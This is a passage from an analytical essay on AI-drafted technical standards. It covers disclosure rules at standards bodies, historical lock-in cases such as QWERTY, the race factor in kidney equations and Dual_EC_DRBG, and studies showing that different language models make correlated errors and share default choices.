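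The penalty for comments could also make a standard worse. If a member of the public used a chatbot to read a draft on stage hoists and commented that it had no rule for a power cut, ESTA would have to dismiss the comment even if it was correct. A committee member could still raise the problem, but only after noticing it independently.

A reader of an ESTA standard knows that its authors were not supposed to use AI, but cannot easily tell whether they complied. Detection software can be wrong, and a clause of one or two sentences gives it little text to analyze.

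### When editing changes a duty

All these bodies except ESTA treat editing as one of the safer uses of AI. But in a standard, a very small edit can change what people have to do. Suppose a standard for emergency departments contains this clause:

> Staff should record a pain score from 0 to 10 before closing the form.

In ISO standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement. The clause uses "should", so a nurse can leave the score blank for a patient who cannot answer. The author asks a chatbot to make the page clearer and more consistent, and it changes "should" to "shall" to match every other clause on the page. Software makers then build forms that require a number, so the request for editing leads to the same false zeros as in the triage example.

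| Policy | Is this use of AI allowed? | Must the standard mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Yes with their own tool, maybe with a national member's, no with a personal one | No |
| W3C Advisory Board | Yes, on the author's own responsibility | No binding rule |
| Carpenter's proposal | Yes | No, since one word is not a substantial part |
| ESTA | No | No |

ESTA forbids the change but could not detect it, because the word "shall" looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Carpenter's proposal bases disclosure on how much of the document AI created. Authors would therefore have to disclose three pages of AI-written background that impose no duties, but not the one word that changed what every nurse must do.

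A better test is whether someone who follows the clause would now have to act differently. The author can check this by comparing the old text with the new. Ordinary software would highlight a single changed word, and an author who knows the difference between "should" and "shall" would probably notice it. If the chatbot had rewritten the whole paragraph, the software would highlight nearly everything, and that one word would be much easier to miss.

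A model could also weaken a duty in a standard by hedging, which could turn a requirement into a recommendation. Feng, who is not a native English speaker, decides what to say in an email and then has an AI draft it in English. The drafts tend to hedge where Feng had taken a clear position, so Feng checks whether each one says what Feng meant, not whether it reads well. There appears to be no published measurement of how often models change duties when they edit standards.

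AI-generated text can also be hard to define. During the February dispute, Christian Huitema described several ways of writing with a model. An author might keep refining a prompt until the result is acceptable, write a draft and ask a model to improve it, do this one paragraph at a time, or type the start of each sentence and accept or reject the model's ending. In the last case, the author has written or approved every sentence, but the model may have supplied most of the ideas. Huitema thought the IETF should ask directly about its actual concerns, which he took to be copyright and plagiarism.

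Carpenter replied that the IETF could not reasonably ask for details and should only ask whether the authors had used AI. That question is easy to answer, but an author who used a chatbot to fix some commas would give the same answer as Wilton, whose draft was mostly AI-written. Farrell and Feng record a related worry from the discussion of their draft, that declarations of AI use could become as common and as useless as cookie banners on websites.

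### Whether authors will disclose

John Levine, another IETF participant, argued in February that people who submit the worst AI-written drafts would lie about using AI. Some might not know enough English to understand the rule, and others might have an employer who pays a bonus for each published RFC. Levine still favoured asking about AI use, but wanted the IETF to prepare for people who would not comply. In another message, Levine suspected that many people who send AI-written emails see nothing wrong with it. They might readily disclose their AI use if asked on a form, but might never think to do so otherwise.

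This is a prediction, and no one appears to have counted how many authors comply with a disclosure rule at a standards body. At least some authors disclose their use of AI voluntarily. Wilton told reviewers, Orie told the mailing list, and Feng described a whole method of working with AI. But all three were comfortable defending their use of AI in public, so they are poor evidence about the people Levine had in mind.

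Whether authors comply with a disclosure rule probably depends on what they could lose by disclosing. At ESTA, a voter who admits that AI helped with the reasons for a vote can lose the vote, so voters have a reason to hide it. Carpenter wanted authors to feel no shame in answering the IETF's question, which would probably get more honest answers. Authors also have to know about the rule, and Farrell and Feng record a comment that newcomers will not know about any such policy and are therefore more likely to break it.

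### Whether review makes disclosure unnecessary

Carpenter did not think the IETF depended on honest answers. He wrote that it is great if AI leads to a better RFC, and added, "If it produces rubbish, we already know how to deal with it." Like public comment on regulations, this approach relies on debate to expose a bad clause, whoever wrote it.

The February complaints partly support this, because experienced participants did notice the bad messages and often explained what was wrong with them. Some people who commented on Farrell and Feng's draft also thought the IETF's slow pace and its meetings offer some protection, since it is hard to conceal reliance on a model for months or in live conversation. But people can complain only about AI text they recognise, so a well-written draft that left out an option would not have drawn a complaint about slop.

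Snijders's account of AI-written reviews is the most direct evidence against relying on the process, because a draft could appear to have several reviews when hardly anyone had read it. Snijders gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is, and there is no report of such a draft becoming an RFC.

Even careful authors and reviewers miss omissions. The ISO and IEC guidance tells experts not to put "any IEC and/or copyrighted work" into unlicensed AI tools. According to a note in the Japanese Standards Association's bilingual edition, the word "ISO" seems to be missing after "and/or". The omission reached the published version. It does little harm, because ISO's standards are copyrighted anyway, and nothing suggests that AI caused it.

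Disclosure would help most if it led reviewers to look harder at the parts a model wrote, but it might do the opposite. Farrell writes that a reader who believes a message is largely AI output can reasonably ignore it as spam. If reviewers treated a disclosed draft that way, they might reject it unread, which would punish honest authors, or let it pass without comment, which would give it less scrutiny than a draft with no disclosure. No experiment seems to have compared how reviewers treat the same draft standard with and without a disclosure.

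Disclosure is also useful after publication, even if reviewers don't use it. If people discover that a model tends to leave "could not assess" out of forms, they will want to find every standard it helped write. Orie's list of agents would identify the model, which a yes-or-no answer would not, but without a machine-readable record someone would have to search the documents one by one.

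## How long choices last in standards that people wrote

The harm a bad clause does depends partly on how long it stays in use. AI-drafted standards are too new for anyone to know how long their clauses will last, and there appears to be no general survey of how long choices last in standards that people wrote. The well-documented cases are famous because a choice lasted a very long time or did serious damage, so they are a poor guide to the average. Many bad clauses presumably disappear at the next revision without anyone writing about them.

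### How early adopters can tip a market

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, used a simple economic model to show that accident can make a choice permanent. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. People arrive in random order and pick whichever offers them more at that moment. If nobody used either yet, half would prefer A and half would prefer B.

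Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version that applies equally well to schemas. Suppose a hospital gets 10 points of benefit from the emergency-department schema it prefers and 8 from the other. Either schema gives it one more point for every ten hospitals already using that schema, because hospitals with the same schema can share data and software. The table is for a hospital that prefers schema B.

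| Hospitals on A | Hospitals on B | Benefit from A | Benefit from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 40 | 30 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 50 | 30 | 13 | 13 | Either |
| 60 | 30 | 14 | 13 | A |

Once A leads by more than 20, even hospitals that prefer B choose A. Every new hospital then widens the lead, so B never catches up.

Until that happens, each new hospital is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk between two points of no return. With the numbers above, those points are a lead of 21 for either schema, if hospitals stick to their own preference when the benefits are equal. From an even start, each schema has a 50% chance of winning, and it takes 441 hospitals on average for one to win. But if A's developer persuades ten hospitals to adopt it before anyone else chooses,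 A's chance of winning rises to 31 in 42, or about 74%.

Reversing the result soon becomes difficult. When A leads by 100, a regulator would have to add more than 8 points to B's benefit to win over even a hospital that prefers B.

Neither schema is better overall in this version, but Arthur also considered a case in which one is. Suppose A starts at 10 points and gains one for every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains three for every ten. The first hospital picks A, and so does every hospital after it. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 points to the next hospital, whereas B would have been worth 31 if the others had chosen it. Each hospital still chose reasonably, because B had no users and was therefore worth only 4 points.

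### The argument over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent years rearranging the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars. Some of these had a more sensible keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

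David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which people learned on Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could find typists trained on it, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard most offices had. By then manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Clinical vocabularies have much the same features. A hospital's software and records must use the same codes, each hospital gains when others use them, and recoding years of old records is expensive.

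David also believed that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's 1932 layout, and their faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the claims of a dramatic advantage for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at no more than 2% to 6%.

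Later estimates also suggest a fairly small difference in speed. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards, and they were 4.0% faster on Dvorak. Puffert quotes a higher estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Even that may be too little to justify retraining, so Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that keeping QWERTY is not a costly mistake. But they never tested David's account of how QWERTY won, which depends on who taught people to type, so QWERTY could still be locked in even if it is nearly as good as Dvorak.

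The same two economists made a more general objection in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). They think it obvious that some past choices last, but doubt that people stay stuck with choices that no longer suit them. If technology B will eventually be much better than technology A, B's owner can sell it cheaply to the first users and recover the money later. Arthur's model excludes this because it assumes that nobody owns either technology. That assumption fits a free standard fairly well. HL7, for example, could not recover a subsidy through later sales of FHIR. But the model also leaves out standards bodies and regulators, which can sometimes decide for everyone at once.

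Britain's small coal wagons are better evidence of costly lock-in than the keyboard. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them in 1915, and they stayed in use until after the Second World War. Scott calculated, in research summarised by Puffert, that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

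### The race factor in kidney equations

Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Measuring kidney function directly takes a lot of work, so laboratories usually measure creatinine and use an equation to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A low eGFR means that the kidneys are filtering little blood.

Two equations for estimating kidney function, MDRD (1999) and its successor CKD-EPI (2009), raised the estimate for any patient recorded as Black. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* attributes this to earlier studies in which Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. According to *Kidney function estimation equations*, CKD-EPI's developers used data from 8,254 people and tested the equation on another 3,896, and it was more accurate than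 the older equations. International guidelines recommended it, and laboratories around the world built it into the software that reports test results.

The factor reached transplant decisions the same way. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. According to a sample patient letter from the Organ Donation Alliance (2023), OPTN uses eGFR values throughout its policies but developed none of the equations. One policy determines when a patient starts to build up waiting time, which raises their priority for a kidney. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, gives the threshold as an eGFR below 20. Patients can also qualify by starting dialysis, so the factor mattered most to people who joined the list before they needed dialysis.

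Take a man of 55 with 3.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood. For men with more than 0.9 milligrams, the equations are:

- 2009: 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if the patient is Black
- 2021: 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

| Equation | Calculation | Score | Below 20? | Creatinine at which a man of 55 qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, not Black | 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6795 | 18.5 | Yes | About 3.3 |
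| 2009, Black | 18.55 × 1.159 | 21.5 | No | About 3.7 |
| 2021, everyone | 142 × 0.1960 × 0.7103 | 19.8 | Yes | About 3.5 |

Under the 2009 equation, a Black man with this test result could not start his waiting time, but a white man with the same result could. If the Black man's score then fell by one point a year, he would lose a year and a half of waiting time. For someone with one Black parent, the outcome could depend on which race box a receptionist had ticked. The last column also shows that, under the new equation, Black men of this age qualify earlier than they did and other men slightly later.

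### The 2021 equation and the corrected waiting times

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the factor. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that its members included kidney doctors, pharmacists, geneticists, statisticians and laboratory specialists. After over 10 months of work, they recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation without race.

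The developers could not simply delete the factor, because the old equation without it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black adults, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. So they recalculated the other numbers too. The change also affected people who were not being considered for a transplant, because the new equation lowers the estimated number of US adults with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million.

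Laboratories switched quickly. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* reports that 30% used the new equation by March 2022. LabCorp switched in February 2022 and Quest Diagnostics in July, and together they account for over 40% of US tests. By late October, 70% of recent reports in a large database of patient records used the new equation. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* cites a 2023 survey in which 65.8% of laboratories used it. Surveys count a small hospital laboratory the same as Quest, so they probably understate how many patients the change had reached.

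OPTN banned race-based scores for transplant purposes in June 2022. That helped new patients but did not restore the time that people already on the list had lost. On 5 December 2022 its board unanimously approved a correction, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, and the rule took effect a month later. According to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), transplant programmes had until 3 January 2024 to tell every patient on their lists about the review, work out which Black patients should have qualified sooner, and apply to have those patients' waiting time backdated. They must still check patients who join the list.

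UNOS's *Median of 1.7 years of waiting time awarded to Black kidney candidates* (2023) reports that 506 patients with corrected waiting times received a kidney in the first six months. By June 2025 the programmes had corrected the records of 21,119 patients. According to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), these patients gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 51,061 years in total. The average gain was 2.4 years, well above the median, so some patients must have gained far more than two years.

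The study behind those figures compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy. The rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among other candidates. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else could have contributed, but another cause is unlikely to have helped only Black candidates at the same time.

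The correction came too late for people who had died on the waiting list. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that the old equations delayed referrals to kidney specialists, and patients who were never referred had no waiting time to correct.

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* disputes that the new equation is better and objects that the push for immediate adoption cut off debate. It argues that a score of 75 on the old equation meant about the same true kidney function in Black and non-Black patients, and that this isn't true of the new one. This is a serious statistical point, and it makes the race factor a debatable choice rather than a plain error. But an average difference between two groups is a weak reason to delay an individual's place in a queue, especially when the racial categories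 are this rough.

A blood test for another substance, cystatin C, could settle much of the argument, because estimates from it do not depend on race or ancestry. But the test costs more and is not widely available. Most laboratories made the change that needed new software, but in the 2023 survey only 7.3% had adopted the new equation that combines cystatin C with creatinine, which needs the additional test.

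### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption relies on numbers that an outsider cannot predict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, publishes approved methods for generating them. In 2006 these methods included Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped to develop.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft warned at a cryptography conference that whoever chose the standard's constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. They did not accuse anyone of doing so. Other cryptographers publicly raised the same concern, but NIST kept the method for another six years.

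Dual_EC_DRBG spread mainly as a default. The security company RSA made it the default in BSAFE, a library of ready-made encryption code, so programmers who bought the library got it without having to choose it. Threatpost notes that a long list of products used BSAFE. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) recounts a December 2013 report that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

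By then the method had lost most of its defenders. In September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which suggested that the agency had sabotaged the method. NIST advised people to stop using it, and RSA did the same a few weeks later. In April 2014 NIST dropped it from a revised draft, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). Route Fifty's *NIST drops crypto algorithm* (2014) reported that NIST advised companies that wanted to follow federal guidance to switch at once, without waiting for the final text. NIST published the final version in June 2015, after another round of comments.

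NIST never announced a finding that the NSA had acted deliberately. Its August 2015 bulletin (NIST, 2015) cites public concern as the reason for the revision and describes only a possible weakness in the method. NIST could withdraw the method without proof of intent because the same document included three other approved methods, and the doubtful one had no advantage that justified the risk.

Some products still contained Dual_EC_DRBG after NIST withdrew it from the standard. NIST explained that some products listed it but used another method by default, and that users might be able to reconfigure the others. Customers could do this only if they knew which method their product used. In December 2015, six months after NIST published the final version, Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had planted unauthorised code in its firewall software, which still contained Dual_EC_DRBG, though with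 constants Juniper had chosen itself.

NIST also reviewed how it writes cryptographic standards and in February 2014 published a draft description of the process for comment. So the damage extended to the agency's reputation, and people had reason to doubt even its sound standards.

### Years to a warning and years to removal

| Choice | Adopted | Public warning or formal review | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
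| QWERTY keyboard | 1873 | Dvorak's rival layout, 1932 | None |
| Small coal wagons | 19th century | Veblen, 1915 | After the Second World War |
| Race factor in kidney equations | 1999, and again in 2009 | Task force, 2020 | Transplant rules, 2022 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | Conference talk, 2007 | Draft in 2014, final standard in 2015 |

The race factor lasted 23 years from the MDRD equation to the transplant ban, or 13 if one counts from 2009. Dual_EC_DRBG lasted nine years. Both lasted this long because the responsible institutions were slow to act. Anyone who read the kidney equation could see the factor, and specialists had explained the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year. Once the institutions acted, the removals each took about two years, from July 2020 to July 2022 and from September 2013 to June 2015 respectively.

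The delay ended for different reasons in each case. The case against the race factor rested on published equations and an argument about fairness, and some hospitals had stopped using the factor before the task force met. The technical argument against Dual_EC_DRBG had been public since 2007, and Snowden's leak added evidence about motive. Without the leak, the method might have stayed in the standard much longer, and leaks of secret documents are not a reliable way to find bad clauses.

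Both were also easier to replace than a keyboard layout. Two computers can exchange encrypted messages even if they generate their random numbers differently, so a company could change methods on its own. In Arthur's terms, it gained almost nothing from using the same method as others. Laboratories could also switch one at a time, but this meant that for some months in 2022 the Black man in the example could have scored 21.5 at one laboratory and 19.8 at another.

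Concentrated control also made change easier. Two companies ran over 40% of US laboratory tests, and OPTN's rules bound every transplant programme in the country. The coal wagons stayed in use until their ownership was similarly concentrated. But concentrated control spreads mistakes quickly too. A default in BSAFE put Dual_EC_DRBG into many products, and one equation determined when Black patients across the country could start accruing waiting time for a transplant.

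### Which of these lessons apply to AI-drafted text

Lock-in does not depend on who wrote the standard. Once hospitals have trained staff and built software around a schema, it is just as hard to leave whether a committee or a chatbot suggested the pain field. The conditions that helped in these cases, especially a ready replacement and an authority that can require its use, should therefore also help with AI-drafted standards.

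Another advantage in the kidney case, which drafters can copy, was that laboratories had recorded the creatinine measurement as well as the score. Transplant programmes could therefore apply a new equation to old results and find out who should have qualified earlier. Similarly, doctors recorded the right code for Tarn syndrome, so after someone adds the missing parent, the insurer can search its old claims for patients it wrongly refused. The emergency department's pain field is much worse because the old zeros would stay ambiguous, so a corrected form would help only future patients.

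Suspicion is a weaker safeguard when a model does the drafting. Cryptographers knew that the NSA had helped with Dual_EC_DRBG, so they had reason to examine it closely and distrust its constants. Readers of an AI-drafted standard often have no such warning. And if a model left out an option because its training data rarely included it, there would be no secret plan to leak.

Specialists could also have too much text to review. The kidney task force spent ten months on one number in one equation, and specialists cannot give that much attention to every category in every standard that a model helps to write. They would have to choose which lines to examine. The number of decisions that depend on a line is probably a better guide than how odd the line looks, because the race factor looked like a routine statistical adjustment.

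AI might shorten some of these delays. Software can already search a vocabulary for missing links and speed up the matching of hospital terms, as in Korea. If recoding old records becomes easy, people can leave a bad standard more easily, which weakens lock-in. But AI could also strengthen lock-in if models tend to recommend established technologies, since that would add to the lead of whatever people already use.

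Even easy conversion cannot recover information that nobody recorded. An author who is unsure about a category, or who took it from a model without much thought, can at least have the system store the original observation with the category.

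## Whether models steer different authors towards the same choices

Standards bodies have never worked in complete isolation. Kingsland copied DeKalb County's rules, and many laws define AI using the OECD's wording. But when two committees write from scratch, one may include an option that the other leaves out, and anyone who compares the documents can find the gap. If both committees start with drafts from similar models, they may leave out the same option.

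No published experiment appears to have compared different models' drafts of the same standard. The evidence comes from programming tasks and test questions, so applying it to standards is an inference.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in a draft. If their mistakes are unrelated, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% get through.

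*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. It uses the correlation between the reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When each reviewer misses 10%, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × the correlation.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this correlation for models that had to pick the better of two answers. The table applies two of the paper's results to the invented reviewers.

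| Reviewers | Correlation | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Identical mistakes | 1 | 10.0% |

The pairing in the second row may be a weaker remedy than it looks, because the open-weight models in that test were also less accurate. If the open-weight reviewer missed 30% of flaws, the pair would miss 4.0%, which is hardly better than two leading models.

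Correlated mistakes matter in drafting too. Suppose ten standards bodies each have a 10% chance of leaving the option "could not assess" out of a form. On average one of them will, whether or not they use the same model. If their mistakes are unrelated, that body can usually find a better form elsewhere. But if they all make the same mistakes, there is a 90% chance that all ten forms include the option and a 10% chance that none does, which would leave no better form to copy.

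### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

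Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap may be harmless, because some wrong options are nearly right and good models may favour them for that reason.

The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A committee that asks several models for a definition might therefore learn more from an answer that differs from the majority than from the majority answer, provided it has a lawyer who can judge the difference.

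Models share mistakes, and so do people, though apparently fewer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on deciding how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same measure, panels of ten people were worth between 4 and 6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been unrelated.

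That experiment scored answers against the majority view of 100 people on sentences that were often ambiguous, so an answer marked wrong could be an unusual but defensible reading. Forecasting questions have definite outcomes. On these, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

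These studies mostly used models that are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Some of the 17 could be faults in the answer key or the automatic marking. If the result is real, estimates based on pairs of models understate the risk that all the models in a larger group will fail together. Drafting a clause is more like writing an answer than picking one from a list, and in another test, on graduate-level science, every model failed 12.7% of the questions when it had to write the answer.

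*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) is the closest experiment to ontology work. It had four models answer yes or no on whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features, which is the same kind of decision an ontology editor makes when entering a disease's attributes. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items. If one model had drafted the entries and the other three had checked them, all 172 errors would have passed.

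### Python, NumPy and other defaults

Models can also converge where several answers are acceptable. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025; first titled "LLMs Love Python") tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly, and asked each model for the initial code 100 times.

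Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a fast language well suited to these projects. When the researchers asked the models to recommend a language, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. If this carries over to standards, the standard a chatbot recommends would often differ from the one it builds into a hospital's software.

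In the same paper, Twist and colleagues gave the models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external code library without naming one. All eight models used the same three libraries most often, and none used more than 39 different libraries. The researchers interpret this as a lack of diversity, although the reference solutions used only 34. Models also used NumPy, a popular library for calculations, on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not, which is better evidence of a habit. They used the data library pandas on 58% of tasks and Polars, a newer alternative, on none.

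When models share a habit, they can spread a known fault to many authors' work. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write code and name the version of each library they used. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of tasks included at least one version with a publicly known security flaw. Most of these flaws were public before the model's training data ended. The models kept choosing the same few old releases, and 1.24.3 made up 43% of all the NumPy versions they named.

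The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so the rate for ordinary code would be lower. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them the permitted versions from an outside source helped a lot. Similarly, a committee might get better results by giving a model the current edition of a terminology than by asking it to be careful.

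### Whether newer models differ

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Any tree would have been correct, but 95% of the answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. A contestable choice of category in a standard or data model is similar, because many authors may end up with the same answer without making an error that a reviewer could find.

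Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave increasingly similar answers, while Claude's latest generation gave less similar ones. Parikh found no overall trend after accounting for the difference between large and small models.

Newer models have also dropped some established tools. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a test by a firm that sells such tests to toolmakers, had Claude Fable 5 add features to four small software projects. The model wrote its own code instead of using an existing product in 21% of its choices, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. For storing temporary data, Fable 5 wrote its own code 57% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. Fable 5 still chose Stripe for payments and GitHub's own service for automated testing every time.

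For standards, this could mean less convergence. A model that can easily write a new schema might do so for every hospital that asks, and the hospitals would then struggle to exchange data. A model might still choose an existing format, since Fable kept to existing products where a replacement would be hard to build, and a format for exchanging records is useful only if others have it too. Coding agents may also behave differently in existing software projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) collected 26,760 changes that agents proposed to such projects, and Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that agents use a wider range of libraries there.

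### HL7's bet on standards that models know

HL7 wants models to handle its standards well. Vreeman (2026), HL7's chief AI officer and head of standards development, makes the case in *Embracing AI as a Force Multiplier for Health Data Standards*. Because HL7 waives its rights in FHIR, anyone can train a model on that format. This year HL7 also began publishing experimental versions in Markdown, a plain text format that omits the clutter of web pages and is easier for models to process.

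According to Vreeman, FHIR is in the training data of the leading models, which can write FHIR code and explain the standard accurately. Vreeman predicts that the standards that succeed "will be those AI systems know best" and warns that bodies that forbid AI use will make their standards less relevant. ESTA takes the opposite approach and bars its participants from submitting any part of its standards to an AI. HL7 can be more open because its members pay for a community and a part in governance rather than for access to documents.

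HL7 has an obvious interest in this prediction and offers no figures for it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. It tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% of them in Python but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two much less common languages. A hospital that chose an obscure data standard might likewise get more broken code from its assistant. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, and a model can read a standard's documentation while it works.

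The Markdown files include drafts that are out for ballot, the stage when people comment on them before approval. This helps reviewers who would otherwise have to work through hundreds of web pages. But if many reviewers put the same draft through similar models, their reviews could all miss the same problems. HL7 also plans to use AI to speed up its own standards development, so a model might have helped write the draft too.

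### How popularity could feed on itself

The concern about lock-in is that each step below makes the next more likely:

1. A popular standard has plenty of free documentation and example code.
2. AI companies train their models on this material.
3. Assistants suggest the standard more often and make fewer mistakes with it.
4. More organisations adopt it and publish their own guides and code.
5. The next models train on those too.

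Gu and colleagues describe such a loop for programming tools. They measured its third step but acknowledge that they could not separate AI's effect from the advantages that popular languages already had. No one appears to have traced a standard through the whole loop.

The loop may also not be automatic. Parikh found that the models' favourite answer was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. When models had to name a vegetable, only 4 of 828 answers were "potato", although that word is more common than "carrot". In models whose training stages could be inspected, fine-tuning on example answers caused the largest shift towards the shared favourites. AI companies may therefore have considerable influence over which standard their assistants prefer, however much documentation each standard has. For instance, Vreeman says that Anthropic has made an add-on that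 helps Claude write FHIR software.

### Compatibility against room for better designs

A standard is meant to get different authors to make the same choices. If ten software companies ask their assistants how to store a pain score and all ten are told to use FHIR, their systems can exchange scores without anyone writing converters. FHIR's format for observations also has an optional element for the reason a value is missing, so nurses would not have to enter a false zero. But if the assistants habitually leave out optional elements, all ten systems will lack a way to record why a score is missing.

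A new format, even a better one, starts with no users, little documentation and no place in any model's training data, which gives the older format a further head start in Arthur's sense. Its designers can reduce this disadvantage by publishing files for assistants to read, as HL7 does, but the files help only once a developer has heard of the format and asks for it by name.

Shared choices can also leave a person without a second chance. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and the models selected people directly rather than helping to write a standard. But differences between systems matter in the same way for a patient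 with Tarn syndrome. If one hospital's vocabulary leaves out the aorta, another hospital's alert can still catch the dangerous prescription, unless its vocabulary has the same omission.

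## Proposals for recording and tracing AI contributions

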